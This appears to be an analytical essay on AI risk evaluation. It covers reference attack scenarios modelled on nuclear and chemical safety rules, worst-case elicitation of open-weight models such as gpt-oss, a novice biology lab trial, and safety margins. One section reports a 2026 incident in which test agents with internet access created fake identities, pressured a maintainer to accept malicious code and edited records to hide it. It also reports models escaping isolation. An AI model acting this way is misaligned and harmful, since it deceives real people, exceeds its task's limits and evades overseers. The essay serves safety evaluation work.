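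*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) calls this pass-or-fail method deterministic safety analysis. Probabilistic safety analysis instead tries to list every plausible chain of failures, often thousands, and estimates how likely and harmful each one is.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, and each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If one pump can cool the plant, the plant passes the deterministic test, which assumes only one failure. A probabilistic analysis also counts the case in which both pumps fail. If the failures are independent, that happens in one pipe break out of 10,000, or about once in 100 million years. But if the operators also mistakenly switch off both pumps in one break out of 1,000, the plant loses its cooling about once in 9 million years. Almost all of that risk comes from the operators'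 mistake, which the deterministic test leaves out.

The 1979 Three Mile Island accident was a cascade of equipment failures and human errors. Touzet and colleagues write that such a sequence had been hard to predict with deterministic analysis, and that probabilistic methods spread after the accident. Regulators kept both approaches, and the American rules for new reactors, issued in March 2026, still include design basis accidents among their risk-informed safety criteria (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

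Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined combine deterministic and probabilistic methods, and they recommend the same for AI. Both methods would be harder for AI developers to use. Deterministic analysis would be harder because no one can calculate from a model's design what it will help an attacker do, whereas a nuclear engineer can calculate fuel temperature from physical laws. Passing a reference scenario would therefore be more like surviving a stress test than meeting a calculated limit. Probabilistic analysis would be harder because it needs failure rates, and AI developers have few.

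### An attacker defined by regulation

Nuclear regulators also have to plan for deliberate attacks. Since 1979, American rules have included a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, plants must defend against these attackers "with high assurance".

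The public version, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes attackers who have military training and are willing to die. They may arrive in several groups through several entrances, with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles, and someone inside the plant may help them. The rule also lists vehicle bombs and, without further detail, "a cyber attack".

Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012) explains that the full design basis threat for nuclear plants specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, but that these details are secret. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the revised threat covered attacks by land, water and internet but not from the air.

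The design basis threat used in nuclear security is the closest precedent for an AI reference scenario. It sets the attacker's skills, help and equipment for every plant, so an operator can't pass a security evaluation by assuming a less capable attacker.

### A tank that empties in ten minutes

American companies that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals must work out how far a release could reach. The Code of Federal Regulations fixes most of the assumptions. For a toxic gas, the company takes the largest amount held in any one vessel and assumes all of it escapes at a steady rate over ten minutes. The company then calculates how far the gas travels before it thins to a listed concentration, and estimates how many people live within that distance.

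The rule also says that a company must assume a wind of 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, and air so stable that the gas hardly mixes with it. EPA's *Atmospheric conditions used for off-site consequence analyses* confirms that a company may assume better conditions only if local records show that the weather was never that bad in the previous three years. The worst-case scenario can include a wall around the tank if the wall would survive the accident, but not protection that needs a person or a power supply.

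Two engineers who follow these instructions for the same tank should get similar distances, even if they use different software. Because the assumptions are the same everywhere, a town can also compare one plant with another.

A smaller vessel may be hotter, under higher pressure or closer to the fence than the largest one. If its gas would travel further beyond the site, the company must use that vessel as the worst case. If another release could reach different people, such as pupils at a school on the other side of the plant, the company adds a second worst case.

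### The worst plausible version

The British government plans for dangers as different as floods, power cuts and terrorism, so it can't define every worst case by a fixed quantity and wind speed. Instead, it asks the department responsible for each danger to write a "reasonable worst-case scenario". According to official guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, this should be a "challenging yet plausible" version of the danger. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes it as the worst plausible version that remains after highly unlikely variations are excluded.

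Officials then estimate how likely the scenario is, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for malicious acts. They look for a representative set of scenarios rather than a complete list of dangers, so that a plan for one scenario also helps with others that have similar consequences. For example, a hospital needs a generator during a power cut, whether the cause is a storm or sabotage.

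The British method covers far more kinds of danger than the chemical rule, which relies on engineers measuring a tank. But the British method depends much more on judgement, and departments could disagree for a long time about what is plausible.

### Six criteria for an AI scenario

These precedents suggest most of what an AI scenario needs, and each requirement can be turned into a check.

**Severity.** A successful attack in the scenario should cause harm at least as bad as the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent. A developer worried about thousands of deaths learns little from a scenario in which a hospital's website is offline for a day.

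The scenario should be credible, meaning that someone could obtain the attacker's skills, money and time. Past attacks are the best evidence of this. Whoever writes the scenario could also record the next worse one they considered and why they rejected it, which gives critics a specific decision to dispute.

One scenario **dominates** another if every model that passes the first would also pass the second, just as a shelf that can hold an adult can also hold a vase.

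A scenario's result should depend on what the model contributes. The result will be the same for every model if the attacker would almost certainly succeed without AI or lacks an essential material. Evaluators can check for this by running the scenario with an old, weak model and with the strongest one they have. If the results are the same, the scenario doesn't yet distinguish between models, though a stronger model may change that. CSIS recommends that evaluators specify which bottleneck the model removes and which physical constraints and human interventions remain.

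A reference scenario should be repeatable, so that two teams working from the same text reach the same verdict. This requires clear writing and enough attempts. Suppose a model fails if attackers who use it succeed more than 20% of the time, and the true rate is 24%. If each team makes 20 attempts, one could easily count three successes (15%) and pass the model, while the other counts seven (35%) and fails it.

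**A reference scenario should not help attackers.** Before publication, specialists should check whether the text would save an attacker any work. A regulator can publish the type of attacker and keep the details secret, as with the design basis threat, but then outsiders can't judge whether the secret part is severe enough.

These criteria can conflict. A stronger attacker makes a scenario more severe but may make it less sensitive to the model, because the attacker needs less help. This conflict is also why dominance often fails.

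### Why the strongest attacker may not be the worst case

Suppose there are two models. Model A explains the basics patiently and well but can't solve hard problems. Model B can solve them, but only for people who know what to ask.

Without a model, a pair of beginners would manage to break into a hospital group's network in 4% of attempts. With Model A they succeed in 24%, and with Model B in 12%. Experienced intruders succeed in 40% of attempts on their own, 46% with Model A and 70% with Model B. (All these percentages are invented.)

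In the beginner scenario, Model A is more dangerous than Model B, with an uplift of 20 percentage points compared with 8. In the expert scenario, Model B is more dangerous, with an uplift of 30 points compared with 6. If the limit is 15 points, each model passes in one scenario and fails in the other, so neither scenario is the worst case for both models.

More skill, money or time rarely makes an attacker less likely to succeed, but uplift doesn't consistently rise or fall with these resources. Uplift can't exceed the attacker's chance of failing without AI, so a state agency that would succeed 95% of the time without it can gain at most 5 percentage points. A complete beginner may also gain little, because so many obstacles remain. The attackers who gain the most are often somewhere between these two, and which ones they are depends on the model.

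*Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends testing at least the easiest harmful attacks, but this is enough only if a model's help grows steadily with its general ability. A developer who tested Model B only with beginners would pass it and miss the help it gives to experts.

Evaluators can test a claim of dominance against past models, and a single exception disproves it. A record without exceptions is weaker evidence in the claim's favor. If 20 models passed the expert scenario and all 20 also passed the beginner scenario, the true share of exceptions could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Even that figure assumes future models will resemble past ones.

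### Choosing scenarios for a cyberattack

The same two models can show how an evaluator might get from many possible attacks to a few scenarios. The evaluator starts with a base case and specifies six features:

- Actor: two people who have worked on an IT helpdesk
- Budget: $20,000
- Time: three months
- Access: a chat window, with a version of the model that does not refuse
- Tools: free, publicly available security software
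- Target: a regional hospital group with average defences

The harm is that the hospitals must turn patients away for a week. The evaluator then changes one feature of the scenario at a time and estimates how often the attack would succeed.

| Change from the base case | No model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 24% | 12% |
| Actor: experienced intruders | 40% | 46% | 70% |
| Budget: $2,000 | 3% | 19% | 9% |
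| Time: one week | 1% | 9% | 3% |
| Access: an autonomous agent | 4% | 30% | 14% |
| Tools: bought from criminals | 10% | 22% | 20% |
| Target: a power grid operator | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Giving the beginners an agent produces an uplift of 26 points for Model A and 10 for Model B, which for each model is at least as large as in any other row with beginners. The evaluator can therefore drop the base case and the rows with less money, less time and bought tools. Bought tools make the attack more likely to succeed without AI, so Model A adds less. The evaluator must keep the experienced intruders, because only they show what Model B can do.

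A regional blackout could harm far more people than a week of trouble at one hospital group, so the evaluator should set a lower limit for the power grid and not drop it just because its uplift is only one point. Changing one feature at a time also leaves a gap, because it tests experts attacking a hospital and beginners attacking a grid, but never experts attacking a grid. Those experts might succeed in 2% of attempts alone, 3% with Model A and 20% with Model B, and the evaluator could not have predicted Model B's uplift of 18 points from the table.

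The evaluator should therefore combine the changes that mattered most. If each of the six features has three possible values, there are 729 combinations, but changing one feature at a time takes only 13 estimates, and testing a few well-chosen combinations adds only a few more. In this example, three scenarios remain: beginners with an agent against the hospitals, experts against the hospitals, and experts against the grid. Before settling on them, the evaluator should also give the experts an agent, since agents increased the uplift for beginners.

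Real estimates would be harder to get, since trials with human participants are slow. Touzet and colleagues describe two alternatives. In a 2025 study, Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve, and asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues chose representative attacks, looked for the steps that hold attackers back most, and measured how much cheaper AI makes them. Expert estimates are quick, but two panels may disagree, so a list based on these estimates is less repeatable than the chemical rule.

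Even a good short list doesn't show which model is more dangerous overall, because that also depends on how many attackers of each kind there are. Suppose 200 pairs of beginners and 10 experienced groups attack hospitals each year, and the beginners use agents. Model A would add about 53 successful attacks and Model B about 23, even though Model B gives the largest uplift in the table. Evaluators could make this comparison with a probabilistic analysis if they knew how many attackers of each kind there were. They can use the pass-or-fail scenarios without knowing this, which is a good reason to start with them.

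### When "credible" means convenient

The people who pay for protection can use the requirement that a scenario be credible to argue for a mild one. In March 2011, a tsunami much higher than the defences of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant flooded the site and knocked out its emergency power, and three reactors melted down. The plant's operator had calculated a few years earlier that such a wave was possible, but had not built defences against it.

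The American design basis threat was also too mild for decades. According to Nuclear Engineering International, in the 1990s it consisted of three attackers and one insider who only supplied information. It had changed little since the 1970s, when experts assumed that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy and that terrorists were not willing to die. The Commission added a vehicle bomb after terrorists used one at the World Trade Center in 1993. In September 2001, nearly twenty attackers who were willing to die struck in four teams.

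In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed new security rules, which it presents in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) as a way of "focusing on credible risks". The Commission estimates in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) that the changes would save up to about $1 billion over 30 years, most of it for the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the accident at Three Mile Island.

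The set of credible AI threat scenarios can change within two years. In 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI* described cyberattacks carried out by AI systems on their own, rather than by people with AI assistance, as speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. If regulators had fixed a list of scenarios in 2024, it might well have left out any in which the model was the attacker.

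An independent regulator solves only part of the problem, since the Commission was independent of the plants' owners and still kept the assumption of three attackers. Leaving less to judgement helps more. The chemical rule requires companies to assume that the largest tank bursts, regardless of how likely that is. An AI standard could similarly require evaluators to assume that the attacker has a version of the model without refusals and the best publicly available agent software, however unlikely the developer thinks that is.

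Requests for milder assumptions aren't always self-serving, because money spent on a very unlikely accident can't be spent on a more likely one. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2002), which represents the industry, asked for an alternative to the break of the largest pipe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later drafted a voluntary rule, described in *Risk-Informed Revision to Emergency Core Cooling Requirements*, that would have divided pipe breaks into two size ranges with different requirements. As of August 2026, Appendix K still included the break of the largest pipe. The industry's request was public, but a developer that writes its own scenario can adopt milder assumptions without asking anyone.

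### Preparing for the wrong disease

A severe and credible scenario can still mislead planners if it is the only one. Before Covid-19, Britain had prepared mainly for an influenza pandemic. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024) lists overreliance on that single scenario first among the Inquiry's findings on risk assessment. Planners had also focused on coping with a disease's effects rather than preventing its spread.

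The influenza scenario did not dominate a coronavirus scenario, because the two diseases called for different preparations. A country that was ready for severe influenza was not necessarily ready for a coronavirus, however many deaths the influenza scenario assumed. Similarly, a developer that prepares only for beginners who attack hospitals might build safeguards that recognise beginners' questions but miss an expert's.

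The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that Britain stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios. The UK government has since said that it strengthened its national risk assessment and brought in more outside challenge. Its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) highlights a pandemic of "disease X", a name for a disease nobody has identified yet.

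A wider range of scenarios takes more work to evaluate, and a long enough list would bring back the problem that reference scenarios are meant to solve. The cyber example suggests adding a scenario when some plausible model could pass all the existing ones but fail the new one. Severe influenza and a new coronavirus would both have qualified under this rule, but a second influenza scenario with slightly more deaths probably would not.

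### A worst case without limits

If evaluators must always consider a worse scenario, they may end up forbidding every model. They could imagine an attacker with unlimited money, a hundred years and a brilliant accomplice in every power station, who would succeed with any model.

An attacker with unlimited resources is useless as a test, even though the scenario sounds cautious. That attacker would succeed with or without a model, so the uplift would be zero. A regulator would have to ban every model if they looked only at the chance of success, or approve every model if they looked only at uplift.

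Each of the established methods limits how severe a scenario it considers. The nuclear calculation assumes one extra equipment failure, and the chemical rule assumes that one vessel empties, even if a closed valve connects it to a second. These limits are partly arbitrary, and a real disaster may exceed them, but they let a regulator say exactly what a plant has been shown to survive.

A severe scenario also doesn't have to lead to a ban. In 2026 comments to the EPA, Earthjustice and other groups wrote that more than 177 million Americans live within the worst-case zone of at least one chemical site. The groups regard this as a reason for stronger protection, and the sites continue to operate. Companies must report the worst case and also analyse at least one more likely release. In that second analysis, they may count alarms, shut-off valves and other active protection that would survive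 the accident.

AI regulators could separate the two uses in the same way. A model would have to pass a few scenarios with limited attackers before release. For more extreme scenarios, the developer would report what could happen and how it would respond, and a bad result would lead to better preparation instead of an automatic ban. Scenarios that are both extreme and irreversible, such as an engineered pandemic that starts with an open-weight model, are harder to place. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so preparing a response is a poor substitute for testing before release.

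## How close does a capability test come to the worst case?

In the hospital example from the previous section, the attackers had three months, $20,000 and a version of the model that does not refuse. A test of that model might give an agent one afternoon on a practice network. If the agent fails, the attackers in the scenario could still succeed, so the evaluator needs to know how far the test's resources fall short of theirs.

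A capability test can differ from the worst case in three ways. Evaluators may draw less ability out of the model than a determined user would. Their test tasks may differ from what an attacker actually has to do. And some of what an attacker would do is illegal or too dangerous to try, even in a test.

### Trying as hard as an attacker would

A test that finds no dangerous capability is reassuring only if the testers tried harder than attackers will. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably do this for amateurs but perhaps not for a state agency, whose abilities are secret. Evaluators have an advantage if they can retrain the model or use a version that doesn't refuse requests, and attackers can't. The safety argument then also depends on nobody stealing the weights, and a developer that publishes them loses the advantage.

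Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they justify the claim that their elicitation matches the efforts of likely attackers. One company's framework earned 75%. The company said it would use further training, tools or teams of cooperating agents, with resources similar to those of the attackers it had in mind, but it gave little detail about those resources.

The simplest thing an attacker can do is keep trying. Suppose a model succeeds at some task in 2% of attempts. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing nothing but failures, while an attacker who makes 200 has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. (This assumes independent attempts. A model that fails for the same reason every time won't improve with repetition.)

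Evaluators can also let each attempt run longer. Longer attempts cost more because developers charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed runs to work out what agents would have achieved on smaller budgets. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents solved more challenges with larger budgets, typically because they could explore for longer and had more chances to recover. On a test of defensive security work, larger budgets did not meaningfully improve results, and the best-scoring model cost less to run than some of the others.

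More compute doesn't always help with hacking either. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling one model's token limit on Cybench from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, even though the model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts.

A model that stops working on a task has not necessarily reached the limit of its ability. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (November 2026) studied agents that exploit software flaws. The agents worked for well over a thousand turns and periodically summarized their work so far. With one method of running the agent, 76% of runs contained at least one summary in which the agent judged the task impossible. Between turns 101–200 and turns 1,501–1,600, the share of responses in which the agent tried to stop rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, and the average gain per hundred turns fell by more than 90%.

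With a different method, agents kept making progress late in the run and finished with higher average capability at a lower average cost. An evaluator who had used only the method with early stopping would have seen the curve flatten and mistaken the method's limit for the model's. The comparison covered only 21 tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tests. But a flat curve is weak evidence that a model has reached its limit, even after a very long run.

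### Removing the refusals

Evaluators who test an ordinary model on harmful tasks partly measure its tendency to refuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's model gpt-oss scored zero on a biology test that calls for long written answers, because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, the copy scored above the human expert level, which the researchers put at roughly 20%.

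For a model that stays on the developer's servers, a helpful-only version gives a good estimate of what a successful attacker could get. The evaluator doesn't have to guess which jailbreaks people will find, because this version answers as if they had already found one. Wallace and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. They treated its scores as an upper bound on what someone could get from o3 by evading its refusals or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions.

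Testing a helpful-only version isn't enough for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model for the harmful task itself. So the evaluator has to test a modified model and decide how much skill and money to put into the modification.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before it released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, OpenAI had to decide how close its tests should come to the worst case. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this was the wrong measure, since determined attackers would not use the model as released. They tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could, then measured how dangerous it had become.

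OpenAI's staff imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's training system. They worked on biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, the other danger OpenAI tracked, because the model was not close to the High threshold there and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

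The study compared the modified model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in both fields, to check how dangerous the model was in absolute terms. It also compared the model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether the release would give attackers anything they couldn't already download.

In biology, the modification improved performance considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The modified model still scored below o3 on every internal test except one, where it led by one point. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most of the biology tests an existing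 open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

In cybersecurity, the modification achieved very little. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many connected steps, no model succeeded even once without hints. None of the other ways the team tried to draw out more ability added more than four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts while privately searching open-source code for flaws, but they would probably attract attention on a live system.

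OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That conclusion contributed to the decision to release.

I think the biology result is the more informative of the two, because the extra training visibly worked and the model still fell short.

The cybersecurity result is harder to interpret because many of the model's failures had little to do with hacking. It misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* later showed, using DeepSeek agents, that better methods of running an agent address failures of this kind, so gpt-oss may have been more capable than OpenAI found.

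Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the worst case. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and most of their tests were harmless proxies. They also did not modify the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were and overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

Before release, METR (2025) reviewed, as an outside party, how OpenAI had tested whether a malicious actor could train the model to High capability. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted some and rejected others. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions that concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using obtainable data. That time limit makes sense for a company with a release date, but people who download the weights can work on them for years.

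*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, and researchers now treat deliberate retraining as a priority in testing open-weight models. However, the study's reference model, o3, quickly became outdated. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, two levels above its rating for o3. In mid-2026, open-weight models were about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks. If that lag also holds for hacking, people will be able to download a model with Astra's abilities by autumn 2027.

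Comparing a new model with those already available may miss a gradual build-up of capability. Wallace and colleagues warn that successive open-weight releases could each add a little and together reach High or Critical.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Even perfect elicitation shows only how well a model does on the test. AI models now outperform experts on several written biology tests, including tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind, which tested whether this ability helps beginners in the laboratory. The CSIS guide cited this trial in the first section.

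The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models.

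Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

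The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to the main measure, but the trial had only nine successes in total, so it was unlikely to detect one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. The researchers calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect.

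By other measures, the models seem to have helped somewhat. The group with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

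The trial also used models that are now well over a year old. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, only about two weeks before the trial ended.

### Why written tests and laboratory work can disagree

Written tests may make a model look more dangerous than it is in a beginner's hands. Experts write the questions in technical language, and the model only has to answer them. A beginner has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and the participants who had AI requested the right materials no more often than those without it. Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

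A capability test can also understate the worst case. Suppose a model answers only 40% of troubleshooting questions correctly. If each of its suggestions has a 40% chance of working, a technician who tries five independent ones has a 92% chance that at least one works. The written test counts only the first answer, whereas the technician can try again and learn from the failures. Someone with more training would also get more from the same model than the novices did. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded a photograph for it to examine.

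The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The participants got a working laboratory and did not have to acquire materials, and the researchers had simplified some steps. But the participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

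A written test can overstate or understate the danger, depending on who is using the model and whether they can check its answers. An evaluator therefore can't always correct the result in the same direction, which is another reason for a reference scenario to specify the attacker's skills.

### What evaluators may not test

Evaluators can quite easily make a hacking test more realistic by connecting the agent to the internet. Britain's AISI did this in July 2026, and its *Incident Report* describes what happened.

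While comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour.

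In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single agent took most of them in one sustained effort.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

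Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks they did so because they were persistently pursuing a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its bounds, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI had not forbidden them to contact outsiders, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. It isn't sure whether the agents understood that the people were real.

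The incident provided evidence about the agents' ability that no planned test could have produced. Evaluators are not allowed to try to trick an unsuspecting programmer into accepting malicious code, even though a real attacker would. Volunteers are a poor substitute because they have agreed to take part and half expect a trick. A test on a sealed network would have shown AISI whether the agents could solve the challenge, but not how they would treat a stranger who stood in their way.

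AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume after three changes:

- tighter controls on internet access, which evaluators now have to justify each time
- monitoring that follows a run as it happens and can flag or block actions outside the task
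- a review of how AISI designs its evaluations and their environments, including checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way

Other testers had similar trouble that summer. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, attributed them to a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator, and paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for leading developers, describes how Irregular left internet access open by mistake and some models then took offensive action in the real world. OpenAI's models, which had broken into Hugging Face, turned out to have compromised four services in all. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports security experts' view that the most capable models may need test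 environments with no outside connection.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes offline environments for training and testing its frontier models. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the barriers. They found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, and OpenAI used these findings to strengthen its defences.

Isolation protects the public, but it makes a test less like an attack. An agent without internet access can't fetch a tool it needs or look up a recently published flaw. Evaluators can stock the environment with copies of common software, but they have to guess what an attacker would look for. After the summer of 2026, isolation seems worth the loss of realism. But it means a model could score lower in October than in July without having become less capable, so evaluators should record alongside each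 score what the agent could reach during the test.

Evaluators may also have no model to test. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Without access, outside evaluators have to rely on the developer's account of its own tests or wait until the model is released publicly.

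## How large should the safety margin be?

A test that falls short of the worst case can still justify releasing a model if the result is far enough below the dangerous level. The safety margin is the distance an evaluator requires between the test result and that level. Building codes use numerical margins, such as the factor of 1.6 on live load. For AI, European rules call for a margin but don't specify its size. Anthropic once published a number but has since dropped it.

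### What the European code requires

Under Measure 4.1 of the European code of practice, a company that signs must sort each of the code's four main risks into tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it must include a safety margin in that decision. The European Commission lists three things the margin has to take into account:

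- changes in the source of the risk, such as abilities that improve after the assessment
- errors in the assessment, such as tests that drew out too little of the model's ability
- failures of safeguards, which people may get around or switch off

The code sets no size for the margin beyond requiring that it be "appropriate". One company could stop at half the dangerous level and another at nine tenths, and each could argue that it had complied. Each would have to explain its margin to the EU's AI Office in a report on its model, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office will therefore be able to compare margins across companies, which nobody outside the companies can do now.

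### Anthropic's buffer

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set a numerical safety margin. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally able model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and to set the tests to raise the alarm at a sixth of the dangerous level.

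Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and the alarm is set at 10, which leaves a sixfold buffer. In the worst case, evaluators test the model just before it reaches 10 units, find nothing, and test it again just before it reaches 40. Training could then continue up to 60 units while they finish the second test. The buffer therefore combines a factor of 4 for the interval between tests with a factor of 1.5 for the time it takes to run them.

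Anthropic dealt with weak elicitation separately. It counted a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of the training budget could make it so. It also tested every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning that don't show up as growth in training.

The warning score was hard to set. To place it at one-sixth of the compute at which a model would become dangerous, Anthropic had to know how test scores would rise with compute up to a level that no model had reached. The policy says only that the company "aimed" for a factor of six.

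By May 2025, Anthropic required a model without stronger safeguards to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but didn't give a number for that margin. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months analysing the risk that remains after its safeguards. A written argument can include evidence that a ratio of computing power misses, but outsiders can no longer calculate in advance when the company should stop.

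### METR's argument from task length

The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2025, METR used this measure to argue that OpenAI's models were still well short of two dangerous capabilities: the ability to speed up AI research more than tenfold, and the ability to acquire resources, run on their own and evade attempts to shut them down.

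METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's newest coding model at the time. It then estimated how far OpenAI could get in the next six months. It resampled its data many times, calculated a growth rate from each sample, and projected that rate forward, assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally able model in-house 60 days earlier. Only 2.5% of the projections exceeded 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. Because other reasonable methods might give a higher figure, METR set an upper bound of 20 hours, about seven times the measured value.

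METR judged that even a 20-hour model could not do either dangerous task, but it didn't say how many hours would be enough, so the safety margin can't be calculated. It relied on experience with earlier agents, which had solved hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine. METR therefore treated the test result as a rough upper limit on what the model could do in the real world, and added nothing for the chance that the test understated the model's abilities. The bound also assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power, and it rested partly on confidential information from OpenAI that METR had not verified.

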